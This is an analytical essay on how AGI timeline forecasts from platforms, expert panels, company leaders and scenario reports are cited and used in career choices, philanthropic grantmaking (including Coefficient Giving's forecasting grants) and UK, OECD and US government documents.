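This record is a good reason to give less weight to forecasts with late dates, especially old ones. But the misses have a common cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. It did, and anyone who had expected it to would have done well on most of the questions, whether from insight or from a habit of expecting everything soon. That habit leads to bad forecasts in other periods. In the exchange under Todd's article, the critic pointed out that Elon Musk had predicted full self-driving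 within about a year almost every year from 2015 to 2025.

Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. According to Epoch AI, some predicted scores of around 90% on a 2025 coding benchmark, but the best models finished the year nearer 80%. Todd counts the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues among the most accurate forecasts, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it predicted. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

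Most of Todd's questions are about benchmarks and revenue, but he also notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. LEAP defines AGI by its performance in actual occupations, so the economic questions may be as useful for judging its forecast of 2050 as the mathematics is.

Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. Nobody knows whether this works over longer periods. If it did, and a leader said in December 2026 that AGI was two years away, AGI would arrive between the end of 2028 and the end of 2032. This is a wide range even for the group with the best recent record, but all of it is well before 2050.

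### Would the writer have quoted it anyway?

A useful test for selective citation is to ask whether the writer would have treated the source the same way if its forecast had been the opposite. Would a sceptic who quotes the LEAP experts' answer of 2050 still have called them the best available authority if they had answered 2030? Would *AI 2027* have opened with the chiefs of the three AI companies if they had said 2050?

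We can't observe the answer, but a writer's other choices give some clues. The best clue is how the writer responded when a source revised a forecast, as Kokotajlo did twice within a year. The AI Futures Project does well on this test with its own forecasts, since it published the delay as well as the reversals. Other clues are whether the writer left out other answers from the same source, as the critic did with 2047, or raised an objection only against unwelcome forecasts.

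Discarding an old forecast is fine if the writer would also discard an equally old one that agreed with them. Todd's objection to a 2022 estimate would meet this standard if he treated Samotsvety's 2023 forecast the same way. ChatGPT's release between the two is a fair reason to treat them differently, but he would then need to explain why progress since 2023 matters less.

Readers can use the test to judge the writer, but it can't show whether the forecast is any good. Todd and *AI 2027* may have opened with company leaders' forecasts because those forecasts supported their case, but the leaders were still closer than the superforecasters on the questions Todd scored.

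Quoting a good track record can also be selective. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its past forecasts and counts 33 as correct, or 48%. Someone who favors the 2027 date could cite that figure, and someone who doubts it could reply that only two of last year's ten forecasts were correct. Neither figure gives the probability of AGI in 2027, because the forecasts vary widely in difficulty. One correct forecast was that a lab in China would make a significant research breakthrough.

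A writer with room for two sentences can avoid most of these problems by quoting a source from each side:

In spring 2026, a panel of AI experts predicted that AGI would arrive around 2050, if it arrived this century at all. That November, researchers at the AI Futures Project gave about a 50% chance that AI more capable than AGI would arrive before 2028.

### Effects on debate and careers

The choice of source could matter a great deal to someone planning a career. A student who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031. The Metaculus forecast implies a slightly better than even chance that a "general AI system" will arrive before then. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and so a much smaller chance by 2031. Someone deciding whether to enrol might reasonably skip the doctorate if they saw only the Metaculus forecast, or hardly think about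 AI if they saw only the LEAP answers.

It is unclear whether students actually decide this way. Todd wrote in the comments that his article was the first chapter of a guide for newcomers who want to help AI go well, and that he expected the guide to increase the number of people working on AI safety. In his experience, nothing makes people take the risks more seriously than believing that powerful AI might come soon. He has probably talked to many such people, but he promotes these careers and gave no figures. Another commenter wrote that they had chosen to act as if AGI would arrive tomorrow, but didn't explain what they were doing differently.

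Surveys show what the public expects but not why. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, where the study was done. It found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Five percent of US workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then, compared with more than half of the staff. In both groups, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The differences between the groups could come from reading quoted forecasts, from using AI at work or, for the staff, from having chosen to work at an AI company.

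LEAP provides weak evidence that the public doesn't follow the headlines closely. Its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and again the following spring. The average rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, but by only 0.07 among the public. But the press reported both delays and rapid progress during those months, so their effects may have cancelled out.

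The influence is easiest to trace among people who write about AI for a living. Mowshowitz collected a series of changed dates within two weeks of METR's report. Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then grew less comfortable with that position and published a reply arguing that people were "updating too quickly". Even these writers were responding mainly to METR's evidence, and it is hard to tell how much the AI Futures Project's new dates added.

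## Using crowd forecasts in grantmaking

Grantmakers usually write down why they fund something, so a forecast's influence should be easier to trace in their work than among students or commentators. One obstacle is that "forecasting" in philanthropy can mean either using forecasts to decide which grants to make or paying people to produce them. A foundation can do one without the other. For example, a foundation that gives Metaculus $3 million may never have used a Metaculus forecast.

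Most of the public evidence on both activities comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder that supports AI safety research.

### A tournament that influenced a grant programme

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. By July 2024, it had granted $25 million. It argued that experts disagreed about whether agents would soon outperform professionals at nearly everything, and that existing benchmarks couldn't settle the question. Most tested short, self-contained answers, which poorly predict whether an agent can do a job.

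Part of the evidence for this came from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants broadly agreed about how fast benchmark scores would rise but disagreed about how dangerous AI would be, so higher scores were unlikely to resolve that disagreement. Open Philanthropy asked for harder tests, including some tasks that would take a professional several hours, hoping the results could change minds in either direction.

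Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, says he has heard that it contributed to the idea for the call. The tournament was only one influence, since the call also cites AI researchers' public statements and other critics of benchmarks.

The tournament's organisers chose the participants, who included subject experts and superforecasters, and had them debate each other as well as forecast. It was not an open platform like Metaculus or Polymarket, so the case is no evidence that funders rely on those platforms. An open platform's single median would also have hidden the useful result, that people who agreed about test scores disagreed about risk.

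In a companion call on the effects of language models, Coefficient Giving named the tournament as a model for the forecasting it wanted to fund. It was especially interested in conditional forecasts of what would follow if AI gained a certain ability.

There seems to be no equally clear public example of a funder using forecasts from an open platform. Coefficient Giving's public records of its forecasting grants are often only two or three sentences long, and they give the grant's purpose but no probabilities. Platform forecasts may have influenced grants without this being recorded publicly.

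Open Philanthropy wrote that its grantmakers often predict the main outcomes of grants they approve, and Coefficient Giving explains that this helps them test and refine their judgment. These grantmakers have read the proposal and spoken to the applicants, so they probably know more than a crowd would about whether a project will succeed. However, outsiders can't look up their forecasts.

### When a new forecast changes the grant

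A forecast about an important event can still make no difference to a decision. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools gives the example of a candidate whose chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, a change that it says "won't have clear policy implications for most individual actors".

A simple calculation shows when such a change does matter. Suppose a funder can afford one of two programmes. Programme A produces 10 units of benefit if AGI arrives by the end of 2032 and 2 if it doesn't. Programme B produces 3 units if AGI arrives by then and 6 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability that AGI arrives in time, the expected benefits are:

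A = 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*

B = 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 3*p*

The two are equal when 11*p* = 4, so A is the better choice once *p* passes 4/11, or about 36%.

| Chance of AGI by the end of 2032 | Expected benefit of A | Expected benefit of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.40 | 5.10 | B |
| 40% | 5.20 | 4.80 | A |
| 45% | 5.60 | 4.65 | A |
| 60% | 6.80 | 4.20 | A |

A rise in the forecast from 45% to 60% strengthens the case for A, but the funder would have chosen A anyway. The smaller rise from 30% to 40% switches the grant from B to A, and a funder who missed it would lose 0.4 units.

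A rise similar to the larger one happened in the summer of 2026, when the Metaculus median date for the stronger AGI question moved earlier and the implied chance of AGI by the end of 2032 went from slightly under 50% to clearly above it. This funder should not have acted on that change. The choice of source would have mattered far more, because B is the better programme if the funder uses the LEAP experts' much later dates.

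The threshold is only as accurate as the funder's estimates of the benefits. If A would produce 7 units instead of 10 when AGI arrives in time, the threshold rises to 50%, and the forecast's move from 45% to 60% then changes the grant. Forecasting platforms don't supply those estimates, which may well be less reliable than the forecast. The forecast's definition of AGI also has to match what the programme prepares for.

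A foundation considering hundreds of grants has hundreds of thresholds, and some probably lie between 45% and 60%. Coefficient Giving's remark is therefore truer of someone making one decision than of Coefficient Giving itself.

A grant memo that quotes a forecast should state the threshold too. For example:

> We prefer programme A if the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 is above about 36%. In late July 2026 Metaculus forecasters put it above 50%. AI experts on the LEAP panel, using a different definition, put it well below 36%, which would favour programme B.

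Anyone who reopens the memo two years later can compare the latest forecast with 36% without redoing the analysis. The memo also shows that the decision depends on which group the funder believes, which a single quoted date would hide.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

Many forecasts can't change a decision, so funders might do better to look for the ones that can. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for finding questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk from AI.

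Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three highly skilled forecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible earlier events that would substantially change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. After a quick screening, they compared 13 of these with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

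Seven or eight superforecasters rated each question in the comparison. They estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. From these answers McCaslin and colleagues calculated the question's value of information, which is how much the forecaster should expect the answer to change their belief:

value of information = P(event) × change in belief if it happens + P(no event) × change in belief if it doesn't

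They measured each change in belief by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and divided the result by its maximum possible value. The score is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer should remove, on average.

For example, suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1% and would raise it to 5% if a certain event happened. If the event has a 10% chance of happening, a question about whether it will happen scores about 9%. If the event has only a 1% chance, the score is below 1%, because the forecaster will probably never have reason to raise the estimate to 5%.

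Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular platform questions (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2040 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but it was not statistically significant with so few questions and raters (p = .10). The best platform question, about whether researchers would succeed in aligning very powerful AI, scored 0.28%. Platform questions about AI-made films and about language models playing chess scored 0.00%.

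The ratio of nine depends heavily on individual raters. The highest-scoring interview question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of bank accounts, voting, travel or the like. Its average score was 3.55%, but one of the eight raters gave answers that scored 25%, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. Using their average instead would reduce the overall ratio by roughly a third. The interview questions would still be well ahead, although a single rater's high score also raised the averages of other questions.

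All the raters in this comparison were sceptics, who put the chance of extinction at about 0.25% on average. McCaslin and colleagues also put some of the questions to 11 worried experts, whose average was about 17%. The experts' third most informative question out of 13 was a platform question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The superforecasters had ranked it 12th. Only four experts rated it, so the evidence is thin, but it is a reason to add "according to sceptical superforecasters" whenever quoting the figure of nine.

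The study acknowledges that the comparison was also somewhat uneven. Platform users pick questions that interest them, and nobody had asked them for questions that would shed light on extinction. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a funder should commission its own questions than that the platforms' questions are bad. But commissioning questions takes a lot of work, since this set required more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers.

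Even a very informative question may not help with a grant if the answer comes too late to act on. An example is the question with the highest score, 6.34%, which was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would respond ineffectively.

The grant calculation also shows that an answer can be informative without being useful. The funder who gives AGI a 30% chance by the end of 2032 prefers B. Suppose the answer to one question would move that chance to either 25% or 35%. The funder would choose B either way, so the answer is worth nothing to this decision. Suppose another question has a one-in-four chance of an answer that raises the probability to 60%, and otherwise lowers it to 20%. At 60%, the funder would switch the grant to A and gain 2.6 units. Beforehand, the question is worth a quarter of that, or 0.65 units, provided the answer arrives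 before the funder has to commit the money.

McCaslin and colleagues measured changes in belief about extinction but didn't ask what any funder would do differently. To use their scores as a guide for grants, someone would need to add the funder's options and the benefits of each. The forecasts are also long-range, and there is little evidence that anyone forecasts accurately over several decades. Some raters at first gave conditional probabilities that contradicted their overall estimate.

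### Abramovitch's case against paying for forecasting

Open Philanthropy paid for the conditional-trees study, as it has for much of the research on forecasting. In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch argued that this kind of spending should stop. He was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold and has made a five-figure sum on real-money markets, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

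His argument concerns effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good. He estimates that its donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, which is enough to expect results. Donors to other causes can point to hens out of cages, lives saved from malaria, or AI laws that passed or nearly did. He knows of no comparable case where a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. He says forecasting was a reasonable long shot to fund, but funders who back long shots have to drop the ones that don't produce results.

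Abramovitch also thinks that donors chose forecasting first and then looked for problems to apply it to. If forecasts were valuable, he would expect most of the money to go to teams of forecasters or to subsidies for markets on important questions, but it has gone to platforms and software. He thinks the funding continues for cultural reasons, because forecasting is an enjoyable game and someone who corrects an AI market from 57% to 53% can feel that they have improved the world's knowledge.

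### What the grant records show

Open Philanthropy's records allow a partial check on the $100 million. *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025), the largest entry, covers two grants totalling $10.08 million over three years. Open Philanthropy had earlier given the institute $6.3 million for research on forecasting methods and a new platform. It also lists five grants to Metaculus, and it gave almost $8 million to a University of Maryland laboratory to build two platforms for policymakers' questions.

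| Recipient | Main purpose | Total of listed grants |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Research, expert panels and tournaments | $17,875,525 |
| Metaculus | Platform development and AI tournaments | $11,882,400 |
| University of Maryland laboratory | Two forecasting platforms | $7,993,780 |
| FutureSearch | A benchmark of AI forecasting | $606,600 |
| Sage | Forecasting software | $550,000 |
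| Total | | $38,908,305 |

These grants come to about 39% of Abramovitch's figure. The list is incomplete, because Open Philanthropy has funded forecasting since 2015 and other donors have backed platforms such as Manifold. A total near $100 million is possible, but Abramovitch gives no breakdown, so a careful writer would attribute the figure to him rather than state it as fact.

Some of Abramovitch's more specific claims are better supported than others. Metaculus did receive millions of dollars a year from 2022 to 2024. He says that Sage has received millions too, but Open Philanthropy records a grant of $550,000, so the rest would have to come from other grants or donors. About half of the money in the table went to Metaculus and the Maryland platforms. Nearly half went to an institute that recruits experts and superforecasters to answer chosen questions, and funding such work is close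 to what he says funders would do if forecasts were valuable.

The total also depends on what counts as forecasting. Open Philanthropy classed four relevant grants as grants on AI risk: $1,071,000 for a panel of AI experts, $358,850 for forecasts about tests that would warn of dangerous AI abilities, and two grants from the 2023 benchmark call, $532,400 to Metaculus and $606,600 to FutureSearch. Counting only the grants labelled "forecasting" would miss about $2.6 million. The last two grants made up almost 5% of the money spent through the benchmark call, which was partly inspired by a forecasting tournament.

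Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund became inactive on 30 March 2026, just over two years after Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program* that forecasting was an official focus area with two full-time staff. Coefficient Giving had planned to grant $8 million to $10 million through its call for AI forecasting tools, but it will now fund fewer projects than it had announced.

The closure notices don't give a reason, so the closure isn't proof that the main funder agrees with Abramovitch. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. Forecasting projects may now have to compete with AI safety projects for the same money, which seems a fairer test than competing only with each other. EA Funds, another funder in the movement, has started a Transformative AI Fund that lists forecasting among the supporting fields it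 will consider.

### Rosenberg's reply

Rosenberg answered Abramovitch at length and began by disclosing his interest in the matter. He runs the Forecasting Research Institute, which he co-founded with the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others. The institute received more funding than any other organization in the table. Rosenberg also co-wrote the conditional-trees study.

His strongest claims are the hardest to check. He says that the institute's work has informed decisions by US security officials and AI companies' policies for handling increasingly capable models, but that he can't share most of the details. He also says that the institute has done commissioned research for Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, but he doesn't name a grant that the research changed.

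The benchmark call is his best public example, because anyone can read it and see that the tournament was part of the reasoning. He also lists citations in newspapers, policy reports and work by well-known commentators. These show that people have noticed the research, but Abramovitch asked for evidence that someone had made a better decision because of it, which citations don't provide.

Rosenberg objects to comparing the institute with work on hens and malaria. He would compare it with think tanks and organizations that publish data for general use, whose benefits are spread thinly over many users. This comparison is reasonable, and it explains why evidence of forecasting's impact is missing, but it doesn't provide that evidence. Rosenberg adds that most attempts to measure the impact of such organizations have disappointed him.

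He concedes that he has been underwhelmed by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters predict AI progress, and says the institute's research would be far more helpful if it identified which experts to trust. This matters more to a grantmaker than the number of citations. The funder in the example would have chosen B because of the late dates superforecasters used to give, and might now regret it.

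The two men also disagree about less than their exchange suggests. Abramovitch mainly criticizes platforms, markets and the hobby around them, while Rosenberg mostly defends paid panels of experts. Rosenberg says that markets have no good way to produce conditional forecasts about policies, give traders little incentive to forecast the distant future, and seem to have had largely negative effects so far. Someone could accept most of both arguments and conclude that funders should pay for panels and leave the platforms to support themselves.

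That view fits the public evidence on grants slightly better than either man's full position, but the evidence is limited to one documented case, in which a tournament of chosen participants, rather than an open platform, influenced grantmaking. In an earlier discussion of Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme, one participant guessed that work on AI timelines had shifted more charitable money than any other research in recent years. If that is right, published dates may influence grants mainly by changing what funders worry about, and grant memos would rarely mention them.

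### What evidence would settle the dispute

More evidence that forecasts are influential would not show that they do good, because influence can also do harm. One critic of Rosenberg's reply argued that superforecasters greatly underestimate the risk of extinction from AI, so an institute that passes on their views to AI companies may have made safety policies worse. Rosenberg replied that superforecasters and subject experts have mostly agreed about biological and cyber risks, the topics the institute has worked on. That answers part of the objection, but both groups could be wrong.

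The confidential cases could be stronger evidence if someone without a stake examined them. Rosenberg says the institute's funders have seen and assessed them, but those funders chose to pay for the work, so they aren't fully independent either. An outside reviewer could read the files, interview the people who made the decisions and publish a verdict that left out confidential details. The reviewer would need to ask what each company or agency would have done without the forecast.

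Grantmakers could collect better evidence themselves with little effort. Before looking at a forecast, they would write down which grant they preferred and what probability would change their mind. Afterwards, they would record whether the forecast crossed that threshold. Coefficient Giving's staff already predict the outcomes of their grants, so they would only need to add two lines to the form.

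A randomised trial would be more convincing. A funder could commission forecasts for a random half of its close decisions and later have reviewers rate how all the grants turned out, without knowing which ones had forecasts. A researcher who works on a platform for social science forecasts told Rosenberg and Abramovitch that she knew of no such trials but was working on one. AI grants would be hard to study this way, because reviewers may need years to judge them and may still disagree about whether they helped.

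Funders could also check their own stated reasons for grants. Open Philanthropy expected its $5.5 million grant to Metaculus to give it and its grantees better tools for planning in areas such as extreme risks from AI. It gave another $3 million the following year, expecting the money to help organizations in those areas make better decisions. It could ask its grantees which plans they changed because of a Metaculus forecast. If hardly any could name one, that would support Abramovitch's view.

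The size of the benefit also matters. Rosenberg points out that governments and philanthropists are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, so a small improvement could justify the cost of forecasting. To repay the $38.9 million in the table, forecasts would need to make $10 billion of such spending about 0.4% more valuable, or $1 billion about 4% more valuable. Both sound achievable, but nobody has measured how much value forecasts add. Abramovitch distrusts arguments that multiply a small percentage by a big number, for the good reason that people are bad at estimating small percentages.

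The benchmark call at least involved a known sum, $25 million. If the tournament had doubled the value of that money, the gain would be about four times the institute's earlier $6.3 million in funding, but it still wouldn't cover everything in the table. Doubling is a very generous assumption, because the tournament was only one of several influences.

A decision log would replace such assumptions with counts. Suppose a funder logs 200 grants averaging $500,000, and forecasts change ten of them. If each changed grant does 50% more good, the gain is worth $2.5 million. That is far more than a few commissioned forecasts would cost, but less than Metaculus received from Open Philanthropy in 2024 alone. Gains to a platform's many other users should count too, so its supporters would need logs from several of them.

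## Using crowd forecasts in government reports and testimony

Government reports on AI usually reach more people than grant memos do, so a carelessly cited forecast in one can mislead many readers. This happened in an otherwise cautious UK document.

### One sentence in a UK report

The Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2025) in 2023 after consulting more than 50 experts, and last updated it in 2025. The paper reports that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave a 50% chance of "human level AI" by dates between 2040 and 2068, and adds that some public surveys and "prediction platforms expect AGI much sooner". Its only source for the platforms is the Metaculus question on the first "weakly general" AI system.

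The sentence compares forecasts of different events. An AI could pass the four tests in the Metaculus question and still be far worse than people at most jobs. Part of the difference between the forecasts comes from Metaculus's easier target, and readers can't tell how much. Metaculus already had a harder question on "general" AI, which would have matched the surveys more closely.

The office also left out the predicted date. In July 2023 The Decoder had reported a median of January 2026, 14 years before the earliest survey date. The office looked at the page in October, so it may have seen a slightly different figure. The cited page now shows a later date.

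A clearer version would have been:

In mid-2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave even odds that a single AI system would pass four tests, including a mathematics exam and a video game, by January 2026. The surveys asked about human-level AI, which is harder to achieve.

The office's own experts gave dates for "an initial AGI" ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some answered never. The office warned in a note that these experts weren't a representative sample. It attached no such warning to the Metaculus forecast, though Metaculus users aren't a representative sample either.

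### Does "a limited tool" include Metaculus?

The Government Office for Science calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" thirteen paragraphs before it cites Metaculus. It considers the tool limited because such forecasts depend on assumptions about the future, can draw on a narrow pool of experts, and often get the pace of technology wrong. They may also ignore regulation, public acceptance and what people could achieve by combining several AI systems.

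Its examples of AI forecasts are two projections from the Alignment Forum and a paper whose title puts the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. None is a crowd forecast, and some of the objections apply more to them than to Metaculus. A model based on computing power leaves out regulation unless the modeler adds it, whereas a Metaculus user who expects strict laws can choose a later date. The objection about narrow expertise applies to both.

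The office doesn't make clear whether its warning covers platforms. In the next paragraph it says that surveys with different questions and definitions are hard to compare, a problem that also affects its own later comparison. Its notes contain two conflicting forecasts, the paper's 1% and the early Metaculus date, but its discussion of when AGI might arrive uses only the Metaculus date.

### Scenarios without odds

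The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) describes five futures, from "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office declines to estimate how likely each one is, because it wants departments to test their policies against all five. It also advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI, which has no agreed definition and isn't necessary for AI to transform society.

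The reference list includes METR, Epoch AI and two posts by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, but no forecasting platform. The office cites one of Altman's posts to support its own prediction that China's energy capacity "will likely provide an advantage over longer timelines". In 2023 the office warned that commercial incentives were "highly likely" to influence what industry figures say. Altman has an interest in making such claims, whether or not they are true, because his company needs enormous amounts of electricity.

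There is a good case for leaving out the odds, because if the office had called one scenario 60% likely, some departments might have planned only for that one. But someone still has to decide which scenarios deserve the most attention. The Department of Health and Social Care, which contributed a case study to the report, used three of the five scenarios, dropped the two in which AI progress slows, and treated high AI capability as a "baseline assumption".

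That may be a sensible way to test a health system under pressure. It also looks like a judgment that a slowdown is unlikely or matters less, and the case study gives no probability to check. A crowd or panel forecast of the chance of a slowdown would have made that judgment easier to question.

### Trend lines instead of crowds

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, but assigns them no probabilities. It draws on published research, interviews with nine experts, and trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete. It also cites company announcements and price lists, but no forecasting platform or panel.

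They asked nine experts when, if ever, AI would exceed human performance on most relevant capabilities. Their summary of the interviews gives no dates. It reports that the experts expected something like the two middle scenarios, that "some" found the fastest one plausible, and that "some" thought progress could halt. It doesn't give the number of experts who held each view, so "some" could mean two of them or six.

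The paper still depends on a numerical guess. For the fastest scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling in the length of tasks takes 10% less time than the one before, a figure they call "relatively arbitrary". The scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time, and in 2034 if it took 3% less. This one assumption can move the date by seven years, only slightly less than the interquartile range of the Metaculus forecast for general AI, which is eight and a half years.

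Even the fastest scenario in the OECD paper soon proved too slow. In August 2025, the best AI succeeded half the time on software tasks about 137 minutes long. In the fastest scenario, that length would first double in seven months, and each later doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, so AI would reach 12-hour tasks in late November 2026. According to the Government Office for Science, AI had already reached them by February 2026, the month the paper came out.

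The office's own figures have a similar problem. The office writes that the length of tasks is doubling about every seven months, but it also reports a rise from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling about every three months. The seven-month figure understated the recent pace because it comes from a longer period that began earlier. In November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Extending a measured trend into the future is also forecasting, so the result isn't necessarily safer to cite than a crowd forecast.

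Officials can also miscopy a measurement. In one passage, Hobbs and colleagues write that OpenAI's GPT-5 can handle tasks of 217 minutes, but their table gives 137. Since 137 minutes is 2 hours and 17 minutes, somebody probably ran the hours and minutes together.

### Odds from a chosen panel

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives odds. It uses the OECD's four scenarios and adds forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the foreword, the aim was to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts. The report grew out of a 2023 summit of world leaders, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it.

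The report cites a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The report gives both medians, 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

The next sentence is harder to use. Bengio and colleagues write that "forecasters' estimates" rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, but they don't specify which forecasters. They probably mean the superforecasters, because the experts' estimate was already above 18%. The passage also leaves out the number of participants, and its only deadline is "the next few years".

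Another passage reports that experts gave AI a 50% chance of scoring 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in a difficult mathematics benchmark. An official could easily shorten this to "experts expect AI to score 75%".

Many of the same people worked on the OECD paper, the UK scenarios and the safety report. Seven of the nine experts the OECD interviewed also have roles on the safety report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs it, and the other six are senior advisers. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, is listed among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the UK scenarios. All three documents also use METR's data on the length of tasks. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

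Forecasters can also influence an official report without being quoted. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project informally reviewed the safety report, and its writing group included a researcher from Epoch AI. Readers can't tell how either of them affected the report.

### Insiders' dates in the US Senate

In the US, one prominent AGI date came from insiders rather than a crowd. At a Senate hearing in September 2024, titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives", Senator Richard Blumenthal said of AGI that "one to three years has been the latest prediction". The witnesses included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who thought a company could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years. If Blumenthal meant that estimate, he presented an early possibility as a prediction.

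A crowd forecast would not necessarily have given the senators a later date. In December 2024, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was December 2026, within Blumenthal's range. Two months later, the median for the harder question was April 2030, well outside that range. An aide could have used Metaculus to support or contradict the insiders, depending on which question they cited.

Witnesses have one clear advantage over a platform, which is that senators can ask them what AGI means, how likely the early date is and what would change their minds. A median doesn't include these details, so the official who cites it has to supply the definition and the range. One remark doesn't show how often lawmakers prefer insiders' dates.

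### AI Pathways

In 2023 Metaculus tried to produce forecasts directly for policymakers through AI Pathways, a project it ran with the Future of Life Institute. The institute, a nonprofit, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. AI Pathways was meant to help US policymakers find the actions that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

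Metaculus brought about 20 people together for a two-day workshop. They were technical experts, policy experts and Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their accuracy. The work had four steps:

1. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030. These varied in how fast AI improved, whether one developer or several led the field, and whether labs and countries cooperated.
2. Experts listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and the organisers ranked these with them.
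3. For the most important twenty or so, they identified US policies and agreements between labs that might make a difference, and turned these into forecasting questions.
4. Mixed teams answered the questions, and Metaculus published the median answers.

In one result on AI hardware policies, the median chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% in one case and 68% in the other. The lower figure presumably assumes the policies are in place, since chip restrictions should keep some developers out.

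The 17-point difference may partly reflect factors other than the policies, because a conditional forecast doesn't isolate their effect. Governments may be most likely to restrict chips after AI has caused public alarm, and that alarm might discourage new developers even without the restrictions. To learn what the policies themselves would achieve, an official would have to ask forecasters to hold everything else constant.

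Each question also had only five or six forecasters on average, and Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". In a group that small, one changed answer can move the median a long way.

Metaculus produced these results with a partner that had taken a public position on AI policy, and the forecasters were closer to an expert panel than to the site's open crowd. Citing the results as "Metaculus forecasts" would suggest that they came from the open crowd. Metaculus disclosed the partnership, and an official who cites the results should mention it too.

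One team also wrote a story to illustrate a scenario in which a pause in AI development lasts. In the story, OpenAI is developing GPT-5 in mid-2025, which was close, since the model came out that August. But the story also puts China at least five years behind, without a model as good as GPT-4. By 2026 the UK scenarios described China as the leader in open-weight AI (models that anyone can download). The story wasn't a forecast, but a policy chosen to fit it might not suit actual conditions.

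Metaculus planned more workshops and hoped they would be "even more directly useful for policy decisions". It is unclear whether any US official used the results of the first one.

### Are platform forecasts hard to cite?

Rosenberg claims that forecasts from platforms are hard to cite in government reports, and his Forecasting Research Institute offers panels as an alternative. The official reports fit his claim. The UK office cited Metaculus in 2023 without giving a number, and cited no platform in 2026. The OECD cited no platform either, and the safety report's writers turned to his institute.

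Officials cite some informal sources, so informality alone doesn't explain why they avoid forecasting platforms. The UK Government Office for Science's 2023 references include forum posts and a personal website, and the OECD's include an OpenAI video on YouTube. Officials sometimes cite anonymous crowds too. The Government Office for Science and Hobbs and colleagues both list the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. However, the leaderboard rates existing models, which is easier to defend than a guess about 2030.

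Rosenberg seems right that platforms are harder to cite than panels. A platform's forecast changes after the report comes out, and readers need to know how the question defines the event. A panel's results have a fixed date, and its organisers can explain who took part. But an official citing a platform can deal with both problems in a sentence or two, by giving the date with the number and explaining the question's criteria. Once a question has closed, the forecast no longer changes, as with the RAND Forecasting Initiative's final 1% forecast for a law regulating AI.

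### Turning a percentage into an official word

UK intelligence analysts use a standard set of terms for probability, called the probability yardstick. The Government Office for Science printed it in the 2023 paper. The examples in the table come from forecasts quoted earlier.

| Official term | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | RAND's crowd on Congress regulating AI before 2026: 1% |
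| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Polymarket on a federal AI safety bill, 30 May 2026: 13% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | The same contract in late April: 27% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Any event by its median date: 50% |
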